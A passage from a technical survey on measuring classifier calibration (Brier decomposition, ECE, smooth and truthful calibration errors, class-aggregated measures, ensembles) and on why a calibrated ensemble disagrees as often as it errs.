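The squared calibration error is the part of the Brier score that the previous section called calibration loss. To derive the split for the top label, let q be the confidence, let C be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a(q) be the accuracy among all inputs with confidence q. Then

q − C = (q − a(q)) + (a(q) − C)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. Among inputs with the same confidence, C averages a(q), so the cross term averages zero. The squares that remain are the calibration part and the refinement part:

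E[(q − C)²] = E[(q − a(q))²] + E[a(q)(1 − a(q))]

For the 100 images, the Brier score is 0.194. The calibration part is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007. The refinement part is 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.187. With several classes, the same argument works if q is the whole vector of probabilities and a(q) is the vector of class frequencies among inputs that share the same q.

The Brier score is a plain average over test inputs, so computing it requires no bins. Bins are needed only to split the score into parts, and the split is exact only if all inputs in each bin have the same confidence. The total score is a poor measure of calibration. In the example, the calibration part is less than 4% of the score, so a slightly more accurate but badly calibrated classifier could easily score better. Nixon and colleagues add that training a network to minimize the Brier score does not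 guarantee calibration.

### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

Binning treats confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 as unrelated if a boundary lies between them. A kernel estimate of the accuracy at confidence q instead averages the outcomes of all test inputs, with weights that shrink gradually as an input's confidence gets further from q. The method extends to full calibration, where the weights depend on the distance between whole vectors of probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) finds that kernels handle these vectors better than bins do but share some of the same limits. A researcher must still choose how quickly the weights shrink.

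Błasiok and colleagues argue that researchers had proposed many such measures without settling what the measures should approximate. They define the distance from calibration of a two-class model f as the smallest average change in its probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated:

dCE(f) = inf E|f(X) − g(X)|, over all perfectly calibrated models g

For the model that gives 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated model gives 0.5 to both inputs. The distance is therefore 0.01, while the model's ECE is 0.49. The definition also applies to top-label calibration, with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes.

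It is not clear how to compute this distance efficiently. It also depends on the inputs themselves, because g may give different probabilities to inputs for which f gives the same one. Calibration measures normally use only the probabilities and the labels, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that no such measure can determine the distance more closely than to within a square. Up to constant factors, the same probabilities and labels could come from a model at distance 0.01 or one at distance 0.1.

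The smooth calibration error achieves this best possible accuracy. For a two-class model it is

smCE(f) = sup E[w(f(X)) (Y − f(X))]

The supremum is over all functions w with values between −1 and 1 that change no faster than their argument. Like the bins of an ECE, w picks out the probabilities at which the model errs in one direction, but it cannot jump between values. In the two-input example, w(0.49) and w(0.51) can differ by at most 0.02, so the smooth error is about 0.005. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes this measure as essentially the best available approximation to the true distance.

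Błasiok and colleagues recommend two other measures that are easier to implement. The Laplace kernel calibration error takes every pair of test inputs, multiplies their errors Y − f(X), and weights the product by exp(−d), where d is the difference between their predicted probabilities. The calibration error is the square root of the average. Replacing these weights with the more familiar Gaussian ones gives a measure that does not reliably track the distance from calibration. The interval calibration error uses bins with random widths and positions, and adds the average width to the result to make it an upper bound on the distance from calibration.

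For anyone who has to use a binned ECE, they also suggest shifting all of the bin boundaries together by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the estimate. With ten bins, the average width is 0.1, which is larger than many published ECEs. A reported ECE of 0.02 from ten bins is therefore much weaker evidence of calibration than it appears.

### Measures that reward the wrong forecast

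A forecaster who knows the true probabilities should not be able to get a better calibration score by reporting something else. Researchers call a measure truthful if it meets this condition, and the ECE does not. In an example from *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), n events have true probabilities 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 events and ten equal-width bins. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has about 100 events in each bin and gets an average ECE of about 0.03 from chance alone. One who reports 0.5 for every event has all 1,000 in a single bin and gets about 0.01, although these forecasts do not distinguish between the events.

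When forecasts are made one after another, a forecaster can also offset earlier bad luck by misreporting later forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) considers a block of fair coin tosses, followed by a block of events that cannot happen and a block of events that are certain to happen. Suppose each block has 100 events and the coin lands heads 54 times. An honest forecaster, who reports 0.5 for every toss and 0 or 1 for the other events, has an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic forecaster who also reports 0.5 for eight of the impossible events has an ECE of zero, because exactly 54 of the 108 events given a forecast of 0.5 occurred.

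Researchers who choose between models by expected calibration error (ECE) may prefer a model because it gives coarser probabilities, whose ECE has less sampling error.

The Brier score is truthful, but it is not a measure of calibration, because its refinement part is positive for many calibrated models. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), some earlier calibration measures, including the smooth calibration error, were approximately truthful when all forecasts are made at once, but none was perfectly truthful. The paper constructs one that is. For more than two classes, *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* shows that the usual approach of measuring the calibration of the top label's confidence does not give a truthful result, even with a truthful two-class measure.

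### The class-aggregated calibration error

Top-label measures leave out most of the probabilities that determine how often two networks disagree. In the previous section's example, a model gives every input the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Its ECE is zero, although its confidence in two of the three classes is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues therefore define CACE, which adds up the deviations from class-aggregated calibration over all confidence values q:

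CACE = ∫ |Σ_k P[Y = k and p_k(X) = q] / Σ_k P[p_k(X) = q] − q| · Σ_k P[p_k(X) = q] dq

The first factor is the gap between accuracy and confidence among all input-class pairs with confidence q. The second is the average number of classes per input with that confidence. If confidence can take only a limited set of values, as with the vote shares of ten networks, the integral becomes a sum. The model in the example has a gap of 0 at confidence 0.6 and a gap of 0.2 at both 0.3 and 0.1, so its CACE is 0.4. CACE is useful here because it is an upper bound on the difference between the expected test error and the expected disagreement rate.

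To estimate CACE from N labelled images and K classes, Jiang and colleagues collect all N × K image-class pairs and sort them by vote share into ten equal-width bins. In each bin, acc(b) is the share of pairs in which the class is the true one and conf(b) is the average vote share. If bin b has m_b pairs, the estimate is

Σ_b (m_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

They pool the classes because few images have mid-range vote shares, and binning each class separately would leave even fewer images in each bin.

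CACE is not on the same scale as ECE because its formula divides by the number of images, not the number of pairs, so the weights add up to K. On CIFAR-10, if the networks agree about most images, on average nearly nine of the ten classes per image have a vote share close to zero. The lowest bin then has a weight of almost 9, so a gap of 0.01 in that bin adds about 0.09 to CACE.

Since the gap at each confidence is at most 1 and the weights add up to K, Jiang and colleagues state that CACE can lie anywhere between 0 and K. Kirsch and Gal lower the maximum to 2. They start from their own version of class-aggregated calibration, in which Ŷ is a random label that follows the model's probabilities. The definition then becomes

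CACE = ∫ |P[p_Y(X) = q] − P[p_Ŷ(X) = q]| dq

The confidences in the true label and in the random label each have a distribution that sums to 1, so the absolute differences between the two distributions sum to at most 2. The bound of K, the number of classes, does not account for only one class per input being correct, which prevents large gaps from occurring in all of the pairs at once. A model that is always certain and always wrong reaches the maximum of 2, because its confidence is always 0 in the true label and 1 in the label it predicts. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the bound of K is 500 times as large as the bound of 2.

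CACE is unstable in the same way as the unbinned ECE. If 0.49 and 0.51 in the two-input example are the vote shares for label 1, CACE is 0.98, but the expected test error is 0.49 and the expected disagreement rate is 0.4998. Disagreement can therefore be close to test error even when CACE is large.

Bins that are too wide can make the estimate too low. Over all N × K input-class pairs, both the accuracy and the average vote share are exactly 1/K, so a single bin always gives a CACE of zero. Kirsch and Gal remark that a single bin would give the difference between test error and disagreement directly, but this does not follow from their definition. Because binning can hide calibration error, the guarantee about error and disagreement applies only to the unbinned CACE, and a small binned estimate does not guarantee that test error and disagreement are close.

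Kirsch and Gal also define a class-wise calibration error (CWCE), which takes the absolute gaps for each class separately before adding them up:

CWCE = Σ_k ∫ |P[Y = k and p_k(X) = q] − q P[p_k(X) = q]| dq

CWCE is never smaller than CACE, because CACE pools the classes, which lets their errors cancel. The previous section described a two-class model that gives class 0 a probability of 0.3 on half of the inputs and 0.7 on the rest, when the true frequencies are 0.4 and 0.8. That model has a CACE of zero and a CWCE of 0.2.

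Nixon and colleagues had already proposed similar measures under other names. Their static calibration error (SCE) uses equal-width bins for each class:

SCE = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_b (n_bk/N) |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of inputs whose confidence in class k falls in bin b. The SCE is a binned CWCE divided by K. The adaptive calibration error (ACE) is the SCE with equal-mass bins.

However, Kirsch and Gal found that the widely used code for these measures, in a Google software library, pools the classes before taking the gaps, which makes its SCE a version of CACE. For the two-class model, the published formula gives an SCE of 0.1 if the bins separate 0.3 from 0.7, while the pooled version gives zero. Both versions are called SCE, and papers such as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still print the class-by-class formula. Readers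 therefore have to check the code behind a reported SCE to know whether it measures the calibration of individual classes.

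## How well calibrated trained classifiers and ensembles are

Most trained classifiers are miscalibrated to some degree, and the usual direction of the error has changed. The large image networks of 2017 were overconfident, while some of the most accurate ones measured in 2025 are underconfident. Averaging several networks' probabilities lowers confidence, which improves calibration when the networks are overconfident but can worsen it when they are underconfident.

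### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this no longer held for the much larger networks then in use. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

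They measured the ECE of 19 combinations of dataset and network, using 15 bins. It was typically between 0.04 and 0.10. Some of the results, before and after a correction called temperature scaling, were:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
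| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| News articles (20 News) | Word-averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| News articles (Reuters) | Word-averaging network | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The house-number network looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its ECE is more than a fifth of its error rate, which is only 1.98% of images. This ratio matters more than the ECE itself for estimating the error rate.

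Guo and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the training loss. Networks usually learn by minimizing the log loss, −log p_Y, where p_Y is the probability the network gives to the true class. Once a network labels nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. The loss on a correctly labeled image is 0.105 at a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.010 at 0.99. On new images, the network gets some labels wrong, and the extra confidence increases the loss on those images. Late in the training of one CIFAR-100 network, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images rose.

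Larger networks can reach a lower training loss, and Guo and colleagues found that the ECE grew as they made a ResNet deeper or wider. It also grew when they used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They don't claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration by itself.

With a positive temperature T, temperature scaling changes the softmax formula to:

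p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For the cat, dog and frog scores in the first section, T = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. After training, one picks the T that minimizes the log loss on labelled images held out from training.

This single number worked better on the image datasets than methods with many more parameters. Matrix scaling, which replaces the scores with arbitrary linear combinations of them, has 10,100 parameters when there are 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted these to 5,000 images, the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.165 to 0.255. When they fitted only a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, so most of the miscalibration was general overconfidence.

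Temperature scaling helps little in estimating error from disagreement. It requires labels from the same kind of data, and with 5,000 labels one could count the network's mistakes directly. It also never changes which class has the highest score, so each network's predicted labels, the disagreement rate and the vote shares all stay the same.

### Newer image and text classifiers

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Two of the best families, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters that a ResNet relies on. Their calibration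 advantage remained after temperature scaling, so it was not only due to a difference in average confidence.

Within most model families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. For one ResNet, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture was a major cause of the differences between families.

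However, their comparisons within a family depend on the choice of bins. Among ResNets that differed in size and amount of training, the ECE after temperature scaling rose with the error rate for some numbers of bins and fell for others. The cause is the sampling bias described in the previous section, which is larger for less accurate models and for larger numbers of bins. The ranking of whole families was more stable, and it mostly held under the Brier score and log loss.

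Later image models, by contrast, are often underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, and found the newer models more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was again a general shift in confidence.

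ConvNeXt and BEiT are both underconfident, even though only ConvNeXt uses convolutions. This counts against architecture as the main cause. Hekler and colleagues mention training data, data augmentation and regularization as other possible causes, but they did not try to separate their effects and tested only one model of each type. One possible cause is mixup, a form of augmentation that trains a network on blends of two images. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) notes that mixup tends to produce underconfident predictions.

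The pattern changed again when Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to medical images (ultrasound, X-ray, skin and retinal). The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Temperature scaling helped about as much as before on the skin images, but less on the other three collections. A good ECE on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the same design will be well calibrated on another task.

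Text classifiers can be much worse calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators that flag harmful passages. The ECE ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models with downloadable weights. Llama flagged too many passages, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful passages and 0.730 on harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. Part of that contrast comes from sorting the passages by their true label, since even a calibrated model looks underconfident on the cases it gets right and overconfident on those it gets wrong. The overall ECE of 0.368 involves no such sorting. Better calibration again did not mean a more useful classifier, since OLMo had the lowest overall ECE but missed the most harmful passages.

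### Why training might produce calibration

Training with log loss encourages calibration because log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If a class in a two-class problem occurs with probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.76. The squared loss behind the Brier score is also proper. A model that minimized either loss over all possible functions would output the true probabilities and so be calibrated.

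Real training searches only a limited family of functions, and the best member of that family may be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which for one input variable fits a single S-shaped curve. Class 0 is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and class 1 evenly between −1 and 3. Where the classes overlap, each makes up half of the inputs. The best-fitting curve rises steadily through the overlap, so some inputs get a probability of 0.7 for class 1 when the true probability is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

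Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for a weaker condition than minimizing the loss over all functions. If class 1 occurs in only 70% of the cases to which a two-class model assigns it a probability of 0.9, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the model's expected loss. No such replacement helps a perfectly calibrated model, because each output is already the best single forecast for the inputs that receive it. So a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function of its output has a lower expected loss, even if a different model would achieve a much lower loss.

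A neural network might not be able to represent every possible relabelling, some of which jump abruptly between nearby values. The main theorem considers only gentle adjustments, in which the amount added to an output changes no faster than the output itself. Let pGap(f) be the most that such an adjustment can lower the expected squared loss of a model f. Then, with smCE as the smooth calibration error from the previous section,

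smCE(f)² ≤ pGap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f)

If no gentle adjustment can save more than 0.0001, for example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The first inequality has a short proof. Write β for the smooth calibration error and w for the function that attains it, so that β = E[w(f(X))(Y − f(X))]. Adding βw(f(X)) to each output changes the expected squared loss by

−2β² + β² E[w(f(X))²]

Since w lies between −1 and 1, the second term is at most β², so the loss falls by at least β². A similar theorem holds for the log loss, where the adjustments are to the score the network computes before turning it into a probability.

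The link to practice is less rigorous. A few extra layers can make a gentle adjustment, so Błasiok and colleagues argue that a designer who could gain much from one would already have added the layers and retrained. They also conjecture that stochastic gradient descent makes such easy improvements on its own. Logistic regression can fail because it has no extra layers to change the shape of its curve.

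The argument can fail when training loss and test loss differ. The theorem requires that no adjustment can lower the loss on fresh data, while training lowers the loss on the training examples. A network with zero training error is right on every training example, so confidence close to 1 is both calibrated and nearly optimal on those examples. On new images, it may be wrong a quarter of the time with the same confidence. Temperature scaling is a simple adjustment, so its success on the networks of 2017 shows that they did not meet the theorem's condition. For models that train on huge datasets, especially in a single pass, the two losses are almost the same, and Błasiok and colleagues expect better calibration.

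This explanation fits the difference between the networks of Guo and colleagues and many later ones, but it does not cover ConvNeXt, for which temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of six. Overfitting would have made ConvNeXt overconfident. If its training altered the images or labels, it minimized the loss on data that differed from the test data, and the theorem would guarantee calibration only on the altered data.

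### Ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, made ensembles that average their networks' probabilities a standard way to get better probabilities. They trained each network with a proper loss on all the training data, and optionally added adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to increase the network's loss. Results were worse when they instead trained each network on a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

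On ImageNet, going from one network to five reduced the error from 22.2% to 19.1% and the log loss from 0.96 to 0.81. Ten networks reached 18.7% and 0.79. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took this as evidence of better uncertainty estimates. The log loss, like the Brier score, also depends on accuracy, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

Averaging the members' probabilities lowers confidence whenever their top classes differ. The three networks from the first section give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "dog" the rest. Their top confidences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, which average 0.70, but the ensemble's top confidence is 0.57. Each member gives the ensemble's top class at most as much probability as its own top class, and less if the two classes differ, so the ensemble's confidence never exceeds the members' average.

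An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. Suppose each member is right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 85%, and the ensemble is right 80% of the time. If averaging the members' predictions lowers the average confidence to 80%, the ensemble's confidence matches its accuracy overall, even though every member is overconfident.

The same effect can make an ensemble underconfident even when its members are calibrated. If the members are right 75% of the time with an average confidence of 0.75, the ensemble's average confidence is at most 0.75. If the ensemble is right 80% of the time, it is therefore underconfident by at least 0.05. Wu and Gales (2021) prove in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if the average confidence of every member and of the ensemble matches its accuracy, the ensemble is no more accurate than its average member. An ensemble that improves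 on calibrated members therefore cannot be calibrated for the top label.

Wu and Gales confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of four network designs. When they first calibrated the members by temperature scaling, the ensembles' accuracy exceeded their confidence. For LeNet, the ECE was 0.116 with no adjustment, 0.032 after adjusting each member before averaging, and 0.022 after adjusting the averaged probabilities instead. For the three more accurate designs, the two methods' ECEs differed by less than 0.003, and one of these ensembles had an ECE of only 0.016 without any adjustment.

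*JUCAL* (2026), a more recent comparison of text and image ensembles, also found that calibrating members before pooling them gave some of the worst ECEs. The same method ranked second overall on other measures, so its probabilities were still useful despite the poor ECE.

These results concern the top label. Wu and Gales also consider a weak condition on all classes, that the average predicted probability of each class over the whole dataset equals the class's frequency. If every member of an ensemble meets this condition, the average of their predictions does too, because each member's average probability for a class is the same number. But a model can meet the condition while its probabilities are wrong at every level of confidence, because the condition only constrains averages over the whole dataset.

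### Corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured calibration on images unlike the training data by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images at five levels of intensity. It compared a single ResNet, the same network after temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks and several other methods. For every method, accuracy fell and the ECE rose as the distortion increased.

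Temperature scaling gave low ECEs on clean and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose sharply on stronger distortions. The temperature corrects for the network's excess confidence on clean images, but not for its loss of accuracy on distorted ones. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the input features in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, scaled probabilities even had a worse Brier score than unscaled ones.

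Ensembles performed best under distortion on both image collections, and five members gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain their advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong distortion. A likely reason is that members disagree more often on distorted images, so averaging lowers the ensemble's confidence more. The ensembles still became less calibrated. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution for each weight did better than ensembles under strong shifts.

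Minderer and colleagues found that the ECE of two newer model families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, rose less with image distortion than that of other families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but usually more robust to distortion.

Hekler and colleagues found that shifts in the data can lower the ECE of underconfident models. Such shifts generally raise confidence relative to accuracy, which makes an overconfident model worse but moves an underconfident one towards calibration. They used ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. Compared with the original test images, ECE on ImageNet-V2 was 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

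Calibration is fragile when it depends on two errors offsetting each other. EVA's underconfidence on clean images helped offset the overconfidence caused by distortion. When Hekler and colleagues corrected that underconfidence by temperature scaling, the scaled model's ECE was higher than the original's by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion. The protection also disappeared when they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, where the ECE rose along with the error rate. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast amounts of similar data, not from the models' designs.

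### From averaged probabilities to votes

Almost all of the measurements above concern softmax probabilities, and calibrated softmax probabilities do not guarantee the calibrated vote shares that the theorem on disagreement requires. Suppose a training procedure produced the same network every time, with perfectly calibrated probabilities and an error rate of 10%. An ensemble that averaged the networks' probabilities would be identical to the single network and equally well calibrated. But the networks would never disagree, so every vote share would be 0 or 1, even though the unanimous vote would be wrong on 10% of the inputs.

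An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities and one that counts their votes give similar results when the members are very confident. A single network's vote gives 1 to its top class and 0 to the others. If its top confidence is c, no class's softmax probability differs from the vote by more than 1 − c. So if the members' top confidences on an image average 0.98, each class's vote share is within 0.02 of its averaged probability. Measurements on averaged probabilities therefore apply better to votes when the networks are highly confident, such as those of 2017, than when they are underconfident, like ConvNeXt. Even in highly confident ensembles, the two can differ considerably on inputs where members are unsure, and most disagreements are likely to occur on those inputs.

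The argument from proper losses does not show that the vote shares are calibrated. Training adjusts each network's probabilities to lower that network's loss, but the vote shares depend on how often separate training runs give the same input different labels, and no term in the loss measures this.

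## Why a calibrated ensemble disagrees as often as it errs

If an ensemble's vote shares are calibrated, two of its networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as one of them errs. Jiang and colleagues named this the generalisation disagreement equality (GDE). It follows from a few lines of algebra, which also show how miscalibration breaks the equality and in which direction. Disagreement predicts the error of an average single network, which can be almost twice the error of the ensemble's majority vote.

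### The equality and its conditions

Let h and h′ be two independent draws from H_A, the distribution of networks that a training procedure A produces. Write ε for the expected test error of one network, E[TestErr(h)], and d for the expected disagreement rate of a pair, E[Dis(h, h′)]. The GDE is the statement that

d = ε

Jiang and colleagues prove that the GDE holds on a test distribution D if the vote shares have class-aggregated calibration on D. They assume nothing about the type of model, so the proof covers decision trees as well as neural networks. The runs may differ in their random seeds, their training samples or both. The test data can come from a different source than the training data, as long as the vote shares are calibrated on it. Checking this calibration requires test labels.

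Both networks must come from the same distribution for calibration to guarantee that their expected disagreement equals their expected error. Suppose that, on a two-class problem, one procedure always produces a perfect classifier, while the networks from another split their votes evenly on every input. Both ensembles are calibrated. A network from the first procedure and one from the second disagree on half of the inputs on average, but the mean of their expected errors, 0 and ½, is ¼.

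The draws must also be independent. If the training set is fixed, it is part of A, so two runs on it are independent as long as their random seeds are. If H_A also includes the random choice of a training sample, each network needs its own sample.

The equality holds on average over runs, and a particular pair of networks can be far from it. Suppose a training procedure produces one of two networks, each half of the time. The two networks give the same correct label to 80% of the inputs. They disagree on the other 20%, and each is right on half of them. The vote shares are calibrated, and each network has an error of 10%. Half of the time, two runs produce the same network and the disagreement rate is 0%. Otherwise they produce different networks and the rate is 20%. The average rate is 10%, as the GDE requires, but no pair disagrees on 10% of the inputs. The experiments in the next section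 show that real pairs come much closer to the average.

### The proof for two classes

Collect all the test inputs for which a fraction q of the networks vote for class 0, so that 1 − q vote for class 1. Two independently drawn networks disagree on such an input if one votes for class 0 and the other for class 1. This can happen in two ways, so the probability is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

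Now compare one network with the true labels. If the vote shares are calibrated, a fraction q of these inputs belong to class 0, and on those a randomly drawn network is wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q of the inputs belong to class 1, where a network is wrong with probability q. The expected error is therefore also

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If q is 0.7, for example, both rates are 0.42. The rates match at every value of q, so they match over the whole test distribution. This calculation assumes class-wise calibration, but it also works under class-aggregated calibration on the set of inputs where either class has a vote share of q.

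In a calibrated ensemble, among inputs with the same vote shares, the true labels occur in the same proportions as the votes. On average, a network therefore disagrees with the true label as often as it disagrees with another network in the ensemble.

On a single input, error and disagreement usually differ. When an ensemble's votes are split 70/30 between two classes, two random networks disagree 42% of the time, whichever class is true. A random network is wrong 30% of the time if the true class has 70% of the votes, and 70% of the time if it has 30%. If the ensemble is calibrated, the class with 70% of the votes is the true one on 70% of such inputs, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, the same as the disagreement rate.

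Disagreement exceeds error on test image 796 in Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment. Of the 60,000 networks, 36,392 (60.7%) label the image correctly, so the average error is 39.3%. Two randomly chosen networks disagree about it at least 47.7% of the time, and more often if the wrong votes are split among several classes.

Nakkiran and Bansal found many inputs on which disagreement was higher than error and many on which it was lower. Calibration explains how these differences can cancel over the whole dataset. The finding contradicts a simpler explanation they had considered, in which each input is either easy enough that every network labels it correctly or so hard that the networks choose among the K classes at random. The two rates would then match on every input. With ten classes, both would be 0 on the easy inputs and 0.9 on the hard ones.

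Jordan used class-wise calibration to derive a formula for how much test error varies between runs. If a fraction w of the networks mislabel an image, the variance of the error on that image is w(1 − w). With two classes, this is half the disagreement rate on the image. Under the GDE, the average disagreement rate equals the expected error ε, so the average variance per image is ε/2. If errors on different images are independent across runs, the variance of the measured error on n images is about ε/(2n). For example, with an expected error of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways. It accounted for 99.6% of the differences between tasks.

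### Any number of classes

Kirsch and Gal give a shorter proof that works for any number of classes. Let q_k(x) be the vote share of class k for input x, and let Ŷ be the label that a randomly drawn network gives to a random input X with true label Y. The fraction of networks that label this input correctly is q_Y(X), so

ε = 1 − E[q_Y(X)]

An independently drawn network agrees with Ŷ with probability q_Ŷ(X), so

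d = 1 − E[q_Ŷ(X)]

Class-aggregated calibration holds exactly when q_Y(X) and q_Ŷ(X) have the same distribution. They then have the same average, so the disagreement d equals the test error ε.

Kirsch and Gal call the average of q_Ŷ(X) the predicted accuracy, because it is the accuracy the networks would have if the true labels followed the vote shares. The disagreement rate is then the error that the ensemble's probabilities imply, and under the GDE, this predicted error equals the test error on average.

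Writing out the two averages gives a formula for the difference between error and disagreement. Let t_k(x) be the true probability of class k for input x. For a clear photograph, it is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Then E[q_Y(X)] is the average of Σ_k t_k q_k and E[q_Ŷ(X)] is the average of Σ_k q_k², so

ε − d = E[Σ_k q_k(X) (q_k(X) − t_k(X))]

The GDE holds exactly when this weighted average of the deviations is zero. Class-aggregated calibration implies the GDE but is a much stronger condition, because it requires every vote share to match the corresponding class frequency.

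### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Grouping the terms by vote share shows which deviations matter. As in the definition of CACE, pair every input with every class. Let m(q) be the average number of classes per input with a vote share of q, and let a(q) be the share of those pairs in which the class is the true one. If the vote share takes a limited set of values, then

ε − d = Σ_q q (q − a(q)) m(q)

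Without the factor q after the summation sign, the sum would be zero for every ensemble, calibrated or not. The vote shares of each input add up to 1 and exactly one class is correct, so any vote shares that are too high are offset by others that are too low. The sign of the difference depends on which vote shares are too high.

In an overconfident ensemble, the high vote shares are too high and the low ones too low. The formula gives more weight to the high ones, so ε − d is positive and disagreement underestimates error. In an underconfident ensemble, the signs reverse and disagreement overestimates error.

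Suppose, for example, that the votes on every input of a two-class problem divide 90% to 10%. Two networks then disagree on 18% of the inputs, whatever the true labels are. The average error depends on how often the majority is right:

| Inputs on which the majority is right | Average error | Disagreement rate | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.18 | Overconfident |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.18 | Calibrated |
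| 100% | 0.10 | 0.18 | Underconfident |

Larger errors in the vote shares can produce larger gaps between the disagreement rate and the average error. In an example from Kirsch and Gal, a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to class A, which occurs 70% of the time. If the probabilities are vote shares, the average error is 1 − (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.62, while the disagreement rate is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32.

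### Why top-label calibration is not enough

Kirsch and Gal point out that an ECE of zero does not guarantee the GDE, because the ECE covers only the top label. The earlier model that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), when the true frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), has an ECE of zero. But if these are vote shares,

d = 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

ε = 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.58

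Disagreement is too low because the networks vote for the second class too often and for the third too rarely. This kind of failure requires at least three classes. With two classes, top-label and class-aggregated calibration are equivalent apart from ties, so a true ECE of zero implies the GDE.

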